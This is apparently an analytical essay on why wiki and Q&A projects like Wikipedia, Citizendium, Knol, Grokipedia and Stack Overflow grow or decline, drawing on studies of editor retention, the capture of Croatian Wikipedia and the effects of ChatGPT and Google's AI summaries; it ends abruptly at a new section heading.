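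The comparison has two other flaws. Nupedia gave Wikipedia its first contributors, so Wikipedia didn't start from nothing. The two projects also differed in many ways at once, including who could write, when review took place, what software they used and whether articles carried a byline. Hill and Shaw attribute the result to openness. Sanger's explanation, in *The Early History of Nupedia and Wikipedia, Part II*, includes openness, easy editing, unsigned articles and a firm focus on writing an encyclopedia. He had thus already proposed most of Hill's theory. His account of openness deserves some weight because he later argued that Wikipedia gave experts too little authority.

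### Citizendium, Knol and Arbital

Later rivals provide a test that Hill's original cases couldn't. Sanger started one of them, Citizendium, which opened in 2007. It was his attempt to combine an expert project with a public one, an approach he had argued for in a memoir of Nupedia published on Slashdot. Anyone could write for Citizendium, but they had to register with some information about themselves and use their real name. People with recognised expertise could settle disputes over content and approve finished articles.

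Citizendium collected around 16,000 articles and approved only about one in a hundred. Gwern, in *'Wikipedia' directory*, lists an article from Citizendium's fifth anniversary that called it "dead in the water". It survived only in the sense that it stayed online. Its entry requirements were milder than Nupedia's, but they still excluded passing readers who would fix a single sentence. Few of the experts whose authority was supposed to attract everyone else joined.

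Google's Knol failed even though the company had plenty of money and engineers and controlled the search engine through which most people found encyclopedia articles. Google opened Knol in 2008. Each article belonged to a named author, who decided whether others could edit it and could take a share of the advertising revenue. Anyone who disliked an article could write a competing one on the same subject. Gwern published an essay titled "Why Knol Already Failed" in 2009, and Google closed the site in 2012.

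Knol's authors had a financial reason to write on popular subjects and very little reason to improve each other's work. A reader looking up a disease might find several articles of uncertain quality, some of them advertising a clinic. Knol fits Hill's third proposition well because ownership was its central feature, even though it was easy to use and its articles resembled ordinary reference works.

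Arbital was a much smaller project, which its team began in 2015 in the hope of building a successor to Wikipedia. Alexei Andreev led it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, supplied the original vision and much of the writing. The team wanted it to explain difficult ideas, especially in mathematics, at a level that suited each reader. They later switched to building a platform for online debate and gave up in 2017, and Andreev then published a postmortem.

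Arbital needed several good explanations of each subject for people with different backgrounds, while an encyclopedia needs only one adequate article. Good explainers are rarer than people who can add a fact. New contributors also had to learn an unfamiliar system of prerequisites and alternative versions before they knew what to write. The team built much of this system before there was a large community to use it, as the technology-minded founders Hill studied had done in the 1990s.

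A rough scoring of these projects looks like this:

| Project | Familiar product | Easy to contribute | Little sense of ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nupedia | Yes | No | No |
| Everything2 | No | Yes | No |
| Citizendium | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Knol | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Arbital | No | Partly | Partly |

The pattern agrees with Hill, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because anyone who fills in such a table already knows which project won. Hindsight can easily influence a rating as vague as "partly". If Citizendium had flourished, for example, the same person would probably have rated its registration form as a low barrier.

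### The advantage of growing first

All three later projects also had to compete with Wikipedia, which could have been enough to make them fail even with excellent designs. An encyclopedia with many articles attracts readers, some of whom become editors and write more articles. In a comment below Skomorokh's article, Seth Finkelstein argued that Wikipedia owed its success to Google's search rankings. Another commenter replied that Google ranked Wikipedia highly because people already liked it and linked to it. Both may be right, since each effect strengthens the other.

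Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability theory, shows how unequal two identical projects can become through early luck alone. Suppose two encyclopedias start with one contributor each, and every newcomer joins one at random, with a probability equal to its current share of contributors. If the first newcomer joins encyclopedia A, A has two of the three contributors, and the next person joins it with probability two-thirds. Before anyone joins, A's long-run share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. In one case out of five, one encyclopedia ends up with more than 90% of the contributors. If newcomers favour the larger project even more strongly, one of the two eventually gets nearly everyone.

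Fernandez objects that attributing Wikipedia's success to luck makes it inexplicable, and that editors who don't know why they succeeded will keep repeating whatever they did before. The warning is fair, but it doesn't show that the luck explanation is false. Design can also matter under the urn model. Nupedia published only one or two articles a month, which was too slow for luck to make it the winner. Design probably determines which projects have a serious chance, and early growth strongly affects which of those wins.

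Wikipedia didn't have this advantage in China. Baidu, the country's dominant search company, opened an encyclopedia called Baidu Baike in 2006. Contributors have to register, they earn points, and the company screens their changes. Baidu Baike became far larger than Chinese Wikipedia, though by Hill's standards it should have struggled. Baidu could send it readers from its own search results, and the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia for long periods. A search engine's help evidently isn't sufficient, since Google could send readers to Knol too, but a strong source of readers and a weak competitor can make up for barriers that would otherwise hold a project back.

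### Grokipedia

Grokipedia was the first rival to Wikipedia that didn't have to find people to write it. Grok, a language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, writes and edits the articles. xAI launched the site on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, more than forty times as many as Wikipedia had after a year, and it has since passed 6 million. Musk considered Wikipedia too left-wing and promised a more complete and balanced alternative.

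Grok also built Grokipedia from existing text, copying hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia articles, as Wikipedia's licence allows, and adding material from elsewhere on the internet (Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*). Musk said programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles, adding, changing and deleting text. According to Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites*, over half of the entries still largely follow Wikipedia, while a smaller number, often on sensitive subjects, differ greatly and cite less reputable sources.

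DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* reports Indicator's finding that 85.3% of Grokipedia's pages on controversial subjects cite at least one source that Wikipedia's editors consider "generally unreliable", compared with 53% of Wikipedia's. Nearly 22% of Grokipedia's pages cite a blacklisted source, compared with 2% of Wikipedia's. Both comparisons rely on the judgment of Wikipedia's editors, whom Musk accuses of bias, and longer articles have more chances to include a bad source. Neither point easily accounts for the elevenfold difference in blacklisted sources, many of which are on the list for reasons that have little to do with politics, such as spam.

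Grokipedia labels its articles as fact-checked by Grok. Adair, a journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in the article about him, seven of them apparently invented. A second article conflated him with a baseball player of the same name and credited him with 19 years in the minor leagues. His Wikipedia biography had no errors and was an eighth as long, though he thought it dwelt on trivial events and lacked criticism of his work. He also credited Grok with finding details in obscure parts of the internet that human editors had missed.

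Readers can't edit Grokipedia, but they can propose corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. In the early months it usually decided in about three minutes. Savage (2026), in *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News*, describes how Grok had invented articles and episodes to criticise his journalism from a conservative standpoint. He got most of the inventions removed with help from a reader who suggested an experiment. The process is faster than many Wikipedia talk-page disputes, but the same model that made the mistake decides whether to correct it, and there is nobody else to ask. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok was increasingly proposing changes as well as approving them, so most edits involved no human.

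Grokipedia then stopped reviewing suggested edits. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, noticed that suggestions had gone unanswered for weeks. To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, they submitted a simple, well-documented fact, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public, and got no reply. They then examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions in the previous three months. Grokipedia's page about ChatGPT had accepted 12 edits on 24 April and none since. To check whether Grok was changing articles without recording it, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date and found the text of every page unchanged.

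By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting for an answer. Junk submissions don't seem to have caused the halt, because 97% of submissions were labelled as factual updates and Grok had been approving about three-quarters of those. The site also displayed many accepted edits as rejected, apparently because a mass rewrite in March had broken the links between suggestions and the passages they referred to. DiResta and Robertson didn't know whether xAI was preparing a new version or had lost interest. Adair reports that updates resumed in late September, after a gap of about five months, and that many articles were still out of date as of November.

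Grokipedia has shown that a company can now produce an encyclopedia's worth of text without volunteers, but it still needs them. Wikipedia's volunteers wrote much of the text it started from. Thirteen people made 42.6% of the human suggestions on Grokipedia, and one submitted more than 8,000 corrections. Those people couldn't keep the site going when xAI stopped. If the Wikimedia Foundation lost interest in Wikipedia's articles, editors would keep updating them as long as somebody paid for the servers.

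Readers haven't left Wikipedia for Grokipedia either. DiResta and Robertson cite an estimate that Grokipedia had 6.7 million visits in June 2026. They also cite a count of about 356,000 references to Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, compared with roughly 25 million to Wikipedia. Through those answers, an outdated or invented claim in Grokipedia can still reach people who have never visited the site.

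### Separate versions for each side

A critic who finds Wikipedia biased could also propose that editors no longer have to agree on a single article. Wikinfo, which a Wikipedia editor founded in 2003, let an article present its subject sympathetically, with criticism in separate, linked articles. Knol let authors publish competing articles. Both designs avoid edit wars and let a minority write without the majority's approval.

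Gwern has objected that parallel versions split a scarce supply of editors. If 12 people are willing to look after an article about a border dispute and it divides into three versions, each version has about four people to find sources, keep out vandalism and update the figures, and the three groups repeat much of the same work. Readers are also likely to settle on the best-known version, leaving the other two with almost no readers.

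Splitting also separates the people most likely to notice each other's mistakes. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, cite research in which politically mixed groups of Wikipedia editors wrote better articles about politics, social issues and science than like-minded groups. The mixed groups had longer arguments, and their articles had to withstand the objections raised. An editor who can move to a version run by people who agree with her no longer has to answer the best objection to what she wrote.

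Wikipedia has accidentally run something close to this experiment. Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian are standard forms of what linguists often treat as one language, and their speakers generally understand each other. Wikipedia still has four editions for them, including one called Serbo-Croatian. Each edition has its own articles, administrators and rules.

### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

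From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia and used it to promote the views of the Croatian far right. The clearest example is its article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp. From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp", and it gave equal weight to the low death tolls claimed by known deniers and the figures of professional historians.

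Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people in 2022 to find out how this happened. Five had mainly worked on the Croatian edition and four on the Serbian one. Most of the others, including a Wikimedia Foundation employee, had roles covering many editions.

According to the interviewees, the takeover began when new administrators replaced the edition's founders, who became much less active between 2005 and 2007. For a time, one of the new administrators was practically the only active "bureaucrat", Wikipedia's term for a user who can appoint administrators. Promotion came to depend on personal friendship. Another leading administrator set up private chat groups, where members agreed on their position before presenting it to everyone else as a consensus.

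The group also placed friends in the role of checkuser. Checkusers can see technical data, such as the internet addresses behind accounts, to catch people operating several accounts at once. With friends in that role, the group could use false accounts to rig elections for administrators and expect not to be exposed. One interviewee said that one of these checkusers eventually fabricated data to protect himself.

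Wikipedia's rules on neutrality and sources still applied, but the administrators decided how to enforce them. One administrator blocked an editor who had complained about far-right bias, calling the complaint hate speech. Administrators also repeatedly deleted additions about gay rights and similar subjects for supposed faults of language or style. Many editors left, which made the remaining group even harder to outvote. A rule that settles disputes in favour of the better argument offers little protection when one side can decide who is allowed to argue.

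Kharazian and colleagues looked for differences between the editions that might explain why only this one fell:

| Edition | Articles | Monthly active editors | Monthly reader devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |

(The figures for editors and devices are averages since 2016.)

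The Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions may have been safe because they weren't worth capturing. The Bosnian edition had few readers. The Serbo-Croatian edition had somewhat more, but one editor called it "invisible" to most Croatian internet users, and another described it as a place for outcasts. It was for people who had tired of nationalism, so someone who wanted to rewrite Croatia's national history would probably not have chosen it.

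Serbian Wikipedia was as attractive a target for takeover as Croatian Wikipedia, so its escape is more informative than that of a less attractive target. One of its founders said that he at first made anyone who stayed for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. This gave power to so many different people that no group could easily take control, and editors recalled that liberals and right-wingers were about equally strong. The Serbian edition also developed written procedures for removing administrators, and restricted voting to accounts at least three months old with enough recent edits. A national charity, Wikimedia Serbia, ran outreach projects that brought in new people and made it more likely that outsiders would notice a takeover.

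The paper concludes that the danger is greatest when a project is a valuable target, a closed group controls promotion, and personal relationships replace formal rules. The third essay in Hill's thesis examined many wikis and found that power tended to concentrate in a few hands as the wikis developed, which makes the first steps of the Croatian story look less unusual. Most of those wikis were presumably never valuable targets.

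With essentially one captured edition and one comparable survivor, though, it is impossible to say how much each factor contributed. Serbian has about 7.3 million native speakers and Croatian 4.9 million, so the Serbian edition had more potential editors whatever its rules. The lack of a procedure for removing administrators helped the group in charge of the Croatian edition stay in power, but that group also had good reason not to write one, so cause and effect may run in both directions. Editors have reported similar abuses on the Azerbaijani, Chechen, Hindi and Japanese editions, which suggests that the Croatian case wasn't an isolated one. These reports don't show which safeguards work, because they cover only editions that drew attention for their problems. A proper test would also have to include the small, informal, badly regulated editions where nothing went wrong.

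People inside the Croatian edition couldn't vote the administrators out, because the administrators controlled the votes. They took their complaints to a site shared by all Wikipedia's communities, and Croatian historians and the regional press criticised the edition publicly. Change took years because Wikipedia gives its language editions a great deal of independence, with little central authority over them. By 2020, largely thanks to volunteers, many of the administrators had lost their positions, and the worst offenders were banned from Wikipedia altogether. The Wikimedia Foundation published its own assessment in 2021, after the main dispute was over.

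Croatian Wikipedia's editors then began to write the rules it had lacked. By July 2022 it had a basic policy on administrators' conduct, though its blocking policy was still a draft that October. One editor said it was finally possible to work there, and that the new administrators had welcomed an article on minority languages that he could never have written under the old ones. But a newer administrator told the researchers that keeping out vandals took up much of the time needed for writing better rules. The edition had regained its independence with far fewer experienced editors than it might have had, and it couldn't appoint replacements for people who had left years before.

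## What activity records show about the loss of contributors

Croatian Wikipedia lost editors because a hostile group ran it, but English Wikipedia lost editors without any such takeover. The number of people making at least five edits a month on English Wikipedia grew from hundreds in 2001 to 56,400 in March 2007, then began a long decline. The Signpost (2020), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, shows a similar pattern across the seven largest language editions. A shrinking audience can't have been the cause, because readership kept rising. The decline also began 15 years before ChatGPT was released.

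### How Wikipedia discouraged good newcomers

The best-known explanation comes from *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012), which attributes the loss of contributors to the way Wikipedia had come to treat new editors. The paper first addresses two simpler explanations. One is that the encyclopedia was nearly finished and needed fewer people. The paper counters that only 0.362% of articles had reached Wikipedia's "good" standard. That figure exaggerates the remaining work, because an article gets the label only after somebody nominates it for review, but many important articles were still poor.

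The researchers also tested whether newcomers had got worse and editors were right to turn them away. The share of newcomers who were trying to help fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, then stayed roughly level. Newcomers had therefore stopped getting worse about a year before the number of editors began to fall. These figures come from a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. The researchers and some Wikipedia volunteers read each person's first edits, without seeing the dates, and judged whether the person was trying to help.

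But editors became more likely to revert edits by well-meaning newcomers. In early 2006, 6.1% of these newcomers had an edit reverted in their first session, and a year later 18.2% did. Over the same year, the share still editing at least two months after their first session fell from 25.6% to 11.7%, and it didn't recover.

Newcomers who had an edit reverted were also less likely to stay than similar newcomers who hadn't. The estimates imply that a well-meaning newcomer with a 25% chance of staying would have about a 17% chance after a revert. But first-session reverts can't account for most of the decline. About 12 more newcomers in every 100 experienced one in 2007 than in 2006, and at the 2006 survival rate only about three of those 12 would have stayed without the revert. Even if all 12 had left immediately, the survival rate would have dropped by about 3 percentage points, but it dropped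 by 14. Deleted articles and later reverts may explain some of the rest. Halfaker and colleagues found that survival fell over time even after they accounted for rejection.

They also blamed the tools editors had built to deal with vandalism. By 2012 a bot called ClueBot NG was undoing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. Another program, Huggle, shows a person one suspicious edit after another, to approve or reject with a single click. In 2006 hardly any well-meaning newcomers lost an edit to such tools. By 2010 the tools made 40% of the reverts of such newcomers' edits.

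When newcomers raised a revert on the article's talk page, as Wikipedia expects, editors who had reverted by hand replied within a week 56% of the time in 2010, compared with 7% for editors who had used Huggle. Hundreds of newcomers tried to discuss a revert with a bot, which never answered. The tools had made it much quicker to reject an edit but no quicker to explain the rejection, and many editors stopped explaining.

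Tool-based reverts seemed to discourage newcomers more than manual ones did, but the estimate is very imprecise, and people may have used the tools on worse edits.

Newcomers also found it harder to change the rules. In 2005 editors proposed 217 new policies and guidelines through a formal process, and 27 passed. In 2011 they proposed only 16. Editors also became more likely to revert changes to existing policies, especially those made by newer editors.

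Wikipedia had reasons for becoming stricter. It had published a libellous biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler, and in 2006 Jimmy Wales urged editors to concentrate on quality instead of quantity. With thousands of new people arriving, losing a few good edits must have seemed acceptable if it meant removing the bad ones. The loss of newcomers was harder to notice, because someone who gives up after one afternoon doesn't usually complain.

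### The same pattern on other wikis

One site's history can't show whether quality controls generally cause a decline. Nathan TeBlunthuis, Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill therefore repeated most of the analysis on 769 of the largest wikis on Wikia, a company that hosts user-run wikis on subjects such as games and television programmes. Their summary, *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (Community Data Science Collective, 2018), reports that the average wiki also grew for a few years, levelled off and then shrank. As the wikis aged, editors reverted newcomers' edits more often, and newcomers became less likely to continue editing. Newer editors also had more trouble changing policy pages.

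These wikis peaked at different times but at similar ages, so it is unlikely that Facebook or smartphones caused the pattern. Both had seemed plausible causes for Wikipedia because its decline coincided with their spread.

The Wikia wikis had too few bots and editing tools for the researchers to test the effect of automation. But they went through the same rise and decline as Wikipedia, so the pattern can occur without those tools. Huggle may have made Wikipedia's decline worse, but it probably wasn't the root cause.

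The choice of large wikis may exaggerate the pattern somewhat, because a wiki chosen for having grown large has had a peak, and most decline after one. But this wouldn't explain why newcomers met more rejection as the wikis got older.

Hill's group has since studied many more projects of this kind, and University of Washington (2025) reports that new content typically starts to decline after five to seven years. In a talk announced by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, Hill argued that newcomers keep arriving but communities become less open to them, and that this may be rational. An established wiki has much more to lose than a new one, attracts more vandals and propagandists, and gains less from the average new edit. Croatian Wikipedia shows that projects need some defence against people who want to misuse them. Even so, a community can make reasonable decisions about individual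 edits and still end up with too few editors.

### Stack Overflow before ChatGPT

Stack Overflow was also shrinking long before chatbots could answer coding questions. The number of questions asked each month peaked in March 2014. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) reports that weekly posts, counting both questions and answers, fell from about 110,000 in early 2016 to about 60,000 in 2022.

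Many programmers blame moderation for the loss of contributors. They say experienced users closed beginners' questions, sometimes with a curt comment, and the beginners didn't come back. The company conceded in 2018 that too many people, especially newer coders, found the site hostile or elitist. Halfaker and colleagues gave essentially the same explanation for Wikipedia, and the results from Wikia make it more plausible.

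Defenders of the moderators reply that Stack Overflow was doing what it was designed to do, which was to build an archive. Once somebody has explained how to reverse a list in Python, the next thousand people can find the answer through a search engine, and a question that nobody has to ask again is a success. Programmers had also gained other places to ask, such as GitHub and chat groups. But new languages and libraries keep appearing, and old ones change, so there should always be questions the archive can't answer.

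Monthly totals can't settle this dispute, because strict moderation and a filling archive would both produce a gradual fall. A better test, copying Halfaker's method, would be to sample first questions from each year, ask programmers to judge them without seeing the dates, and check which of the people who asked reasonable ones returned. If reasonable questions had become more likely to be closed, and the people affected left more often, the critics would have a strong case.

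Stack Overflow's slow decline became a fast one in the last week of November 2022. Moderation is a poor explanation for this change, because nobody overhauled the site's moderation that week.

### A model of contributor flow

These studies all rely on a simple piece of accounting:

contributors next year = those who stay + readers who convert

Suppose an encyclopedia has 10 million readers and 10,000 contributors. Each year 80% of contributors stay, and one reader in 5,000 becomes a contributor. The project keeps 8,000 people and gains 2,000, so its size doesn't change. If readership then falls by 10% and stays there, only 1,800 people join each year. The encyclopedia has 9,800 contributors after one year and 9,640 after two, and the number gradually approaches 9,000, which is the yearly intake divided by the share who leave each year (1,800/0.2). Contributors eventually fall by the same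 10% as readers, but by only 2% in the first year.

The table compares this case with two others. In one, readership falls by 10% every year. In the other, readership does not fall, but the share of readers who become contributors drops by 54%. The survival of well-meaning newcomers on Wikipedia fell by the same percentage between early 2006 and early 2007.

| Contributors, starting from 10,000 | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
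|---|---|---|---|
| Readership falls 10% once | 9,800 | 9,328 | 9,107 |
| Readership falls 10% every year | 9,800 | 8,007 | 5,417 |
| Conversion falls 54% once | 8,914 | 6,350 | 5,153 |

A project can lose readers for several years before the loss of contributors becomes obvious. In the second case, the project has lost 41% of its readers after five years but only 20% of its contributors. By the time the number of contributors looks alarming, much of the further decline is certain to follow unless more readers return or more of them become contributors.

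The model's main weakness is that it treats all readers alike. Somebody who looks up an actor's age and leaves within ten seconds was perhaps never going to become an editor, so losing that visit may not reduce the number of editors. But ten seconds is long enough to notice a spelling mistake, and many people start editing by correcting one.

The share of contributors who stay may also depend on the size of the audience. The economists Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu found that after the Chinese government blocked Chinese Wikipedia in 2005, editors outside mainland China reduced their contributions by about 43% on average, even though they could still use the site. People seem to write less when fewer people are there to read and respond. The arithmetic above leaves out this effect, so it may underestimate the harm from losing readers. But the block removed a large part of the audience and many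 fellow editors at once, so a gradual loss of readers might not have the same effect.

### What ChatGPT did to Stack Overflow

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Over the next six months, Stack Overflow's weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to 40,000. At the earlier rate of decline, a loss of that size would have taken years. Some of the loss would have happened anyway, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues looked for similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less.

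The researchers chose four comparison sites. The Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, mostly serve people in countries where ChatGPT wasn't officially available. Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow deal with university and research mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at in early 2023. The researchers compared the change on Stack Overflow with the change on these sites, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if Stack Overflow loses a third of its posts while the comparison sites lose 11%, it ends up with about 25% fewer posts than if it had also lost 11%.

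Their actual estimate was also about 25% by the end of the six months. The average over the whole period was lower, at 15%, because people took time to start using ChatGPT. That average has a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly 5% to 24%. For questions alone, the average was 10%, which could more easily be due to chance.

The comparison is valid only if all five sites would have changed in similar ways without ChatGPT. They had changed similarly during most of 2022, and leaving out the Russian and Chinese sites didn't overturn the result. If some Russian and Chinese programmers reached ChatGPT through a VPN, which disguises a user's location, the comparison sites also lost posts to it, and the true effect on Stack Overflow was larger. The researchers therefore regard 25% as a minimum.

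The details also suggest that ChatGPT caused the decline. Posts about Python and JavaScript fell especially fast, and in general the fall was larger for languages with more public code on GitHub, which gave ChatGPT more examples to learn from. In a survey of Stack Overflow's users, those who had adopted ChatGPT were only 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute every week than otherwise similar programmers. The survey may understate the difference, because people who had already left the site were unlikely to respond.

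Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen found a similar decline using a different method. They estimated a fall of about 20% within 15 weeks by comparing Stack Overflow with a weighted mix of other data, which represented the site without ChatGPT. They found no comparable decline in Reddit communities for software developers. They attribute this to people going to Reddit partly for each other's company, which a chatbot doesn't replace as easily as a technical answer. This interpretation is reasonable, and it fits the complaint that Stack Overflow gave people little reason to stay once they could get answers elsewhere. But Reddit differs from Stack Overflow in many other ways, including its rules on what people may ask, so the comparison can't show that friendliness made the difference.

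### Which posts disappeared

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used votes to test whether ChatGPT had mostly taken over bad questions, in which case the fall in posting might be harmless or even useful. They classed a post as good if it had more votes for than against after five weeks, and as bad if it had more against than for. The share of bad questions barely changed after ChatGPT appeared, and the shares of good and bad answers didn't change noticeably either. Duplicates made up only about 3% of posts, so they can't explain the loss.

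The researchers also divided posts by how many the author had written before:

| Author's earlier posts | Estimated change in posts |
|---|---|
| None | −8% |
| 1–10 | −22% |
| 11–100 | −22% |
| More than 100 | −15% |

By these figures, beginners weren't the main group to leave, but Burtch and colleagues found a decline concentrated among newer users. This disagreement is unresolved, and it matters because the next generation of experts comes from newcomers.

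Votes are a crude measure of quality. A clear question about a common problem gets many votes because many people share it, while a question about a strange bug in an obscure library may get none. A working paper by Neha Sharma finds that the questions people still ask on Stack Overflow are more novel. Novelty can rise even if the average score doesn't. ChatGPT was best at problems already widely discussed in public, so it makes sense that programmers would bring it those problems first and still ask other people about the unusual ones.

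Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had good reason to stop their comparison in mid-2023. By 2024, programmers in Russia and China had capable models of their own, and models had become much better at mathematics, so no unaffected sites were left to compare. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow kept falling, to about 30,000 in spring 2024. AI is very likely the main cause of the collapse since then, but no estimate of its share is as reliable as the one for the first six months.

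### Google's summaries and Wikipedia

Wikipedia has been less affected. King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown but challenges remain, warn researchers* describes a study that found no drop in use after ChatGPT's release, although use grew more slowly in languages where ChatGPT was available than in those where it wasn't. Search engines may be a bigger threat, because most of Wikipedia's readers arrive through them.

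Google made AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers above the usual links, a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024. An overview often draws on Wikipedia and links to it, so it could send readers there or make the visit unnecessary. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured the net effect in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). They compared monthly visits directly from search engines to English articles with those to the German and French articles on the same subjects, whose readers were much less exposed to the American launch. Each comparison covered about half a million articles.

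Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French ones. That is roughly 100 million fewer visits a month. Seeing an overview must reduce search visits by more than 5%, because many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and Google shows an overview for only some searches. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found overviews on 13.7% of trending searches in March and April 2026, but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

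The two numbers are similar, but the estimate is less certain than that makes it seem, because it evidently depends a good deal on which language represents a world without overviews. An earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, put the fall at about 15%, and other researchers still cite it. That version counted all page views, whatever their origin, and compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. When Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan later applied their new method to Japanese, they still got 16.5%. They trust the German and French comparisons more, partly because Japanese Wikipedia has a very different audience and the Japanese comparison covered fewer months.

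It also depends on whether English and the other languages would otherwise have followed similar trends. The researchers could rule out an effect of zero only if the trends drifted apart by less than 40% of the largest monthly divergence before the launch in the comparison with German, and 35% in the comparison with French. This leaves some room for doubt, but all the comparisons point to a loss, and a test on the months before the launch showed no sign that English had already started to fall behind.

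*What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure. Google had said earlier, in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, that total clicks from ordinary search results to websites had been "relatively stable year-over-year", and that slightly more of them were "quality clicks", meaning that the person didn't quickly return to Google. Wikipedia could still have lost visits, because the total covers every site on the web, and shops and forums could gain what encyclopedias lose. Google's point about quality deserves more attention, because the lost visits may well have been brief. Wikimedia's data show how many people arrived from a search engine, but not how long they stayed or whether they learned what they wanted.

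In the model above, a permanent 5% loss of readers eventually reduces a project's contributors by 5%, if the conversion rate holds. That loss is small compared with the halving of newcomer survival in 2006 and 2007. By this measure, Wikipedia has so far lost far more editors through its own treatment of newcomers than through Google's summaries. This could change if the summaries become more common or if editors lose motivation as their audience shrinks. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan raise the second possibility but didn't test it.

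### Both sites in late 2026

Wikipedia is losing readers but is in no immediate danger. The Wikimedia Foundation reported an 8% fall in human page views for 2025. As The Independent explains, the fall came to light only after the Foundation improved its bot detection, because automated visits had been counted as human. The Foundation blames AI answers and social change in how people look for information, but a year-on-year comparison can't separate the two, so the 5% estimate is better evidence about AI. In its plan for 2026–27, the Foundation says traffic from Google is in "structural decline".

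The number of editors is harder to compare with the past. The recent count of more than 600,000 covers all languages and includes people who made a single edit, while the 56,400 counted in March 2007 had each made at least five edits that month on the English edition alone. The number of regular editors on English Wikipedia fell for years after 2007 and roughly levelled off in the mid-2010s, so comparing the two counts directly would wrongly suggest large growth.

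The Foundation has warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. It can't do much about Google, so it is also trying to improve the other numbers in the model. It plans to guide people through writing a first article and to combine the newcomers' page with the moderators' page (The Signpost, 2026). It will judge these changes partly by whether new articles avoid deletion and whether editors return within two weeks. Both targets are sensible given what Halfaker and colleagues found.

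The number of new questions in Stack Overflow's public database fell by about three quarters in nine months, from 3,862 in December 2025 to 969 in September 2026. The September total is about 32 questions a day and about 0.5% of the 2014 peak. A reported figure of about 300 for one month probably covers only part of that month. The database omits deleted questions, but they can't explain a fall of this size.

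### Losing questions and losing checkers

Losing routine questions may not harm Stack Overflow. Somebody who asks a chatbot how to sort a list gets an answer in seconds, and no volunteer has to read the question, find the duplicate and vote to close it. If no other questions had disappeared, the site would be smaller and its experts' work would be more interesting.

Easy questions also gave people who weren't yet experts something to answer, and therefore a way to become regular contributors. A student who can't diagnose a memory fault in a database may still be able to explain a loop. If a chatbot answers all the questions about loops, the site has to recruit people who can already diagnose memory faults, and there are far fewer of them.

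The loss of people who check answers is more serious. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced and expert users reduced their answers more than their questions, possibly because answering brings less recognition when fewer people are watching. These users are the most likely to notice that a popular answer has a security flaw. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, each post still received about as many votes as before, so voting was not yet falling faster than posting. This is reassuring, but the evidence covers only new posts in early 2023.

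Old posts need checking too, and that work doesn't shrink when people stop asking new questions. Stack Overflow had about 58 million questions and answers by mid-2023, and they probably need more maintenance over time, as software changes and more of the answers become wrong. If the number of new questions and the number of experts both halve, each expert has as many new questions as before but twice as much of the archive to look after. English Wikipedia has a milder form of the same problem, with about four times as many articles as in 2007, when its number of regular editors peaked. Bots can revert obvious vandalism on all of them, but they can't detect that a town's population has changed or that a cited study has been retracted unless someone has given them a reliable source to check.

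Moving questions into private chats also removes a kind of checking that activity counts don't measure. When someone posted a wrong answer on Stack Overflow, a stranger could correct it in a comment that later readers could see. A programmer who catches a chatbot's mistake usually just fixes her own code. The next person with the same problem may get the same wrong answer, and has no way of knowing that someone has already found the error.

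## What trading records show about prediction markets

A trader who spots a mistake in a prediction market's price can make money by correcting it, and everyone sees the new price, whereas a programmer who catches a chatbot's mistake gains nothing by telling anyone. Exchanges record every trade, and Polymarket's records are public because it runs on a blockchain. Researchers have used such records to study how accurate prices are, whose trades make them accurate and how people cheat. Their results on accuracy seem to conflict, partly because the studies score forecasts in different ways.

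### How to score a forecast

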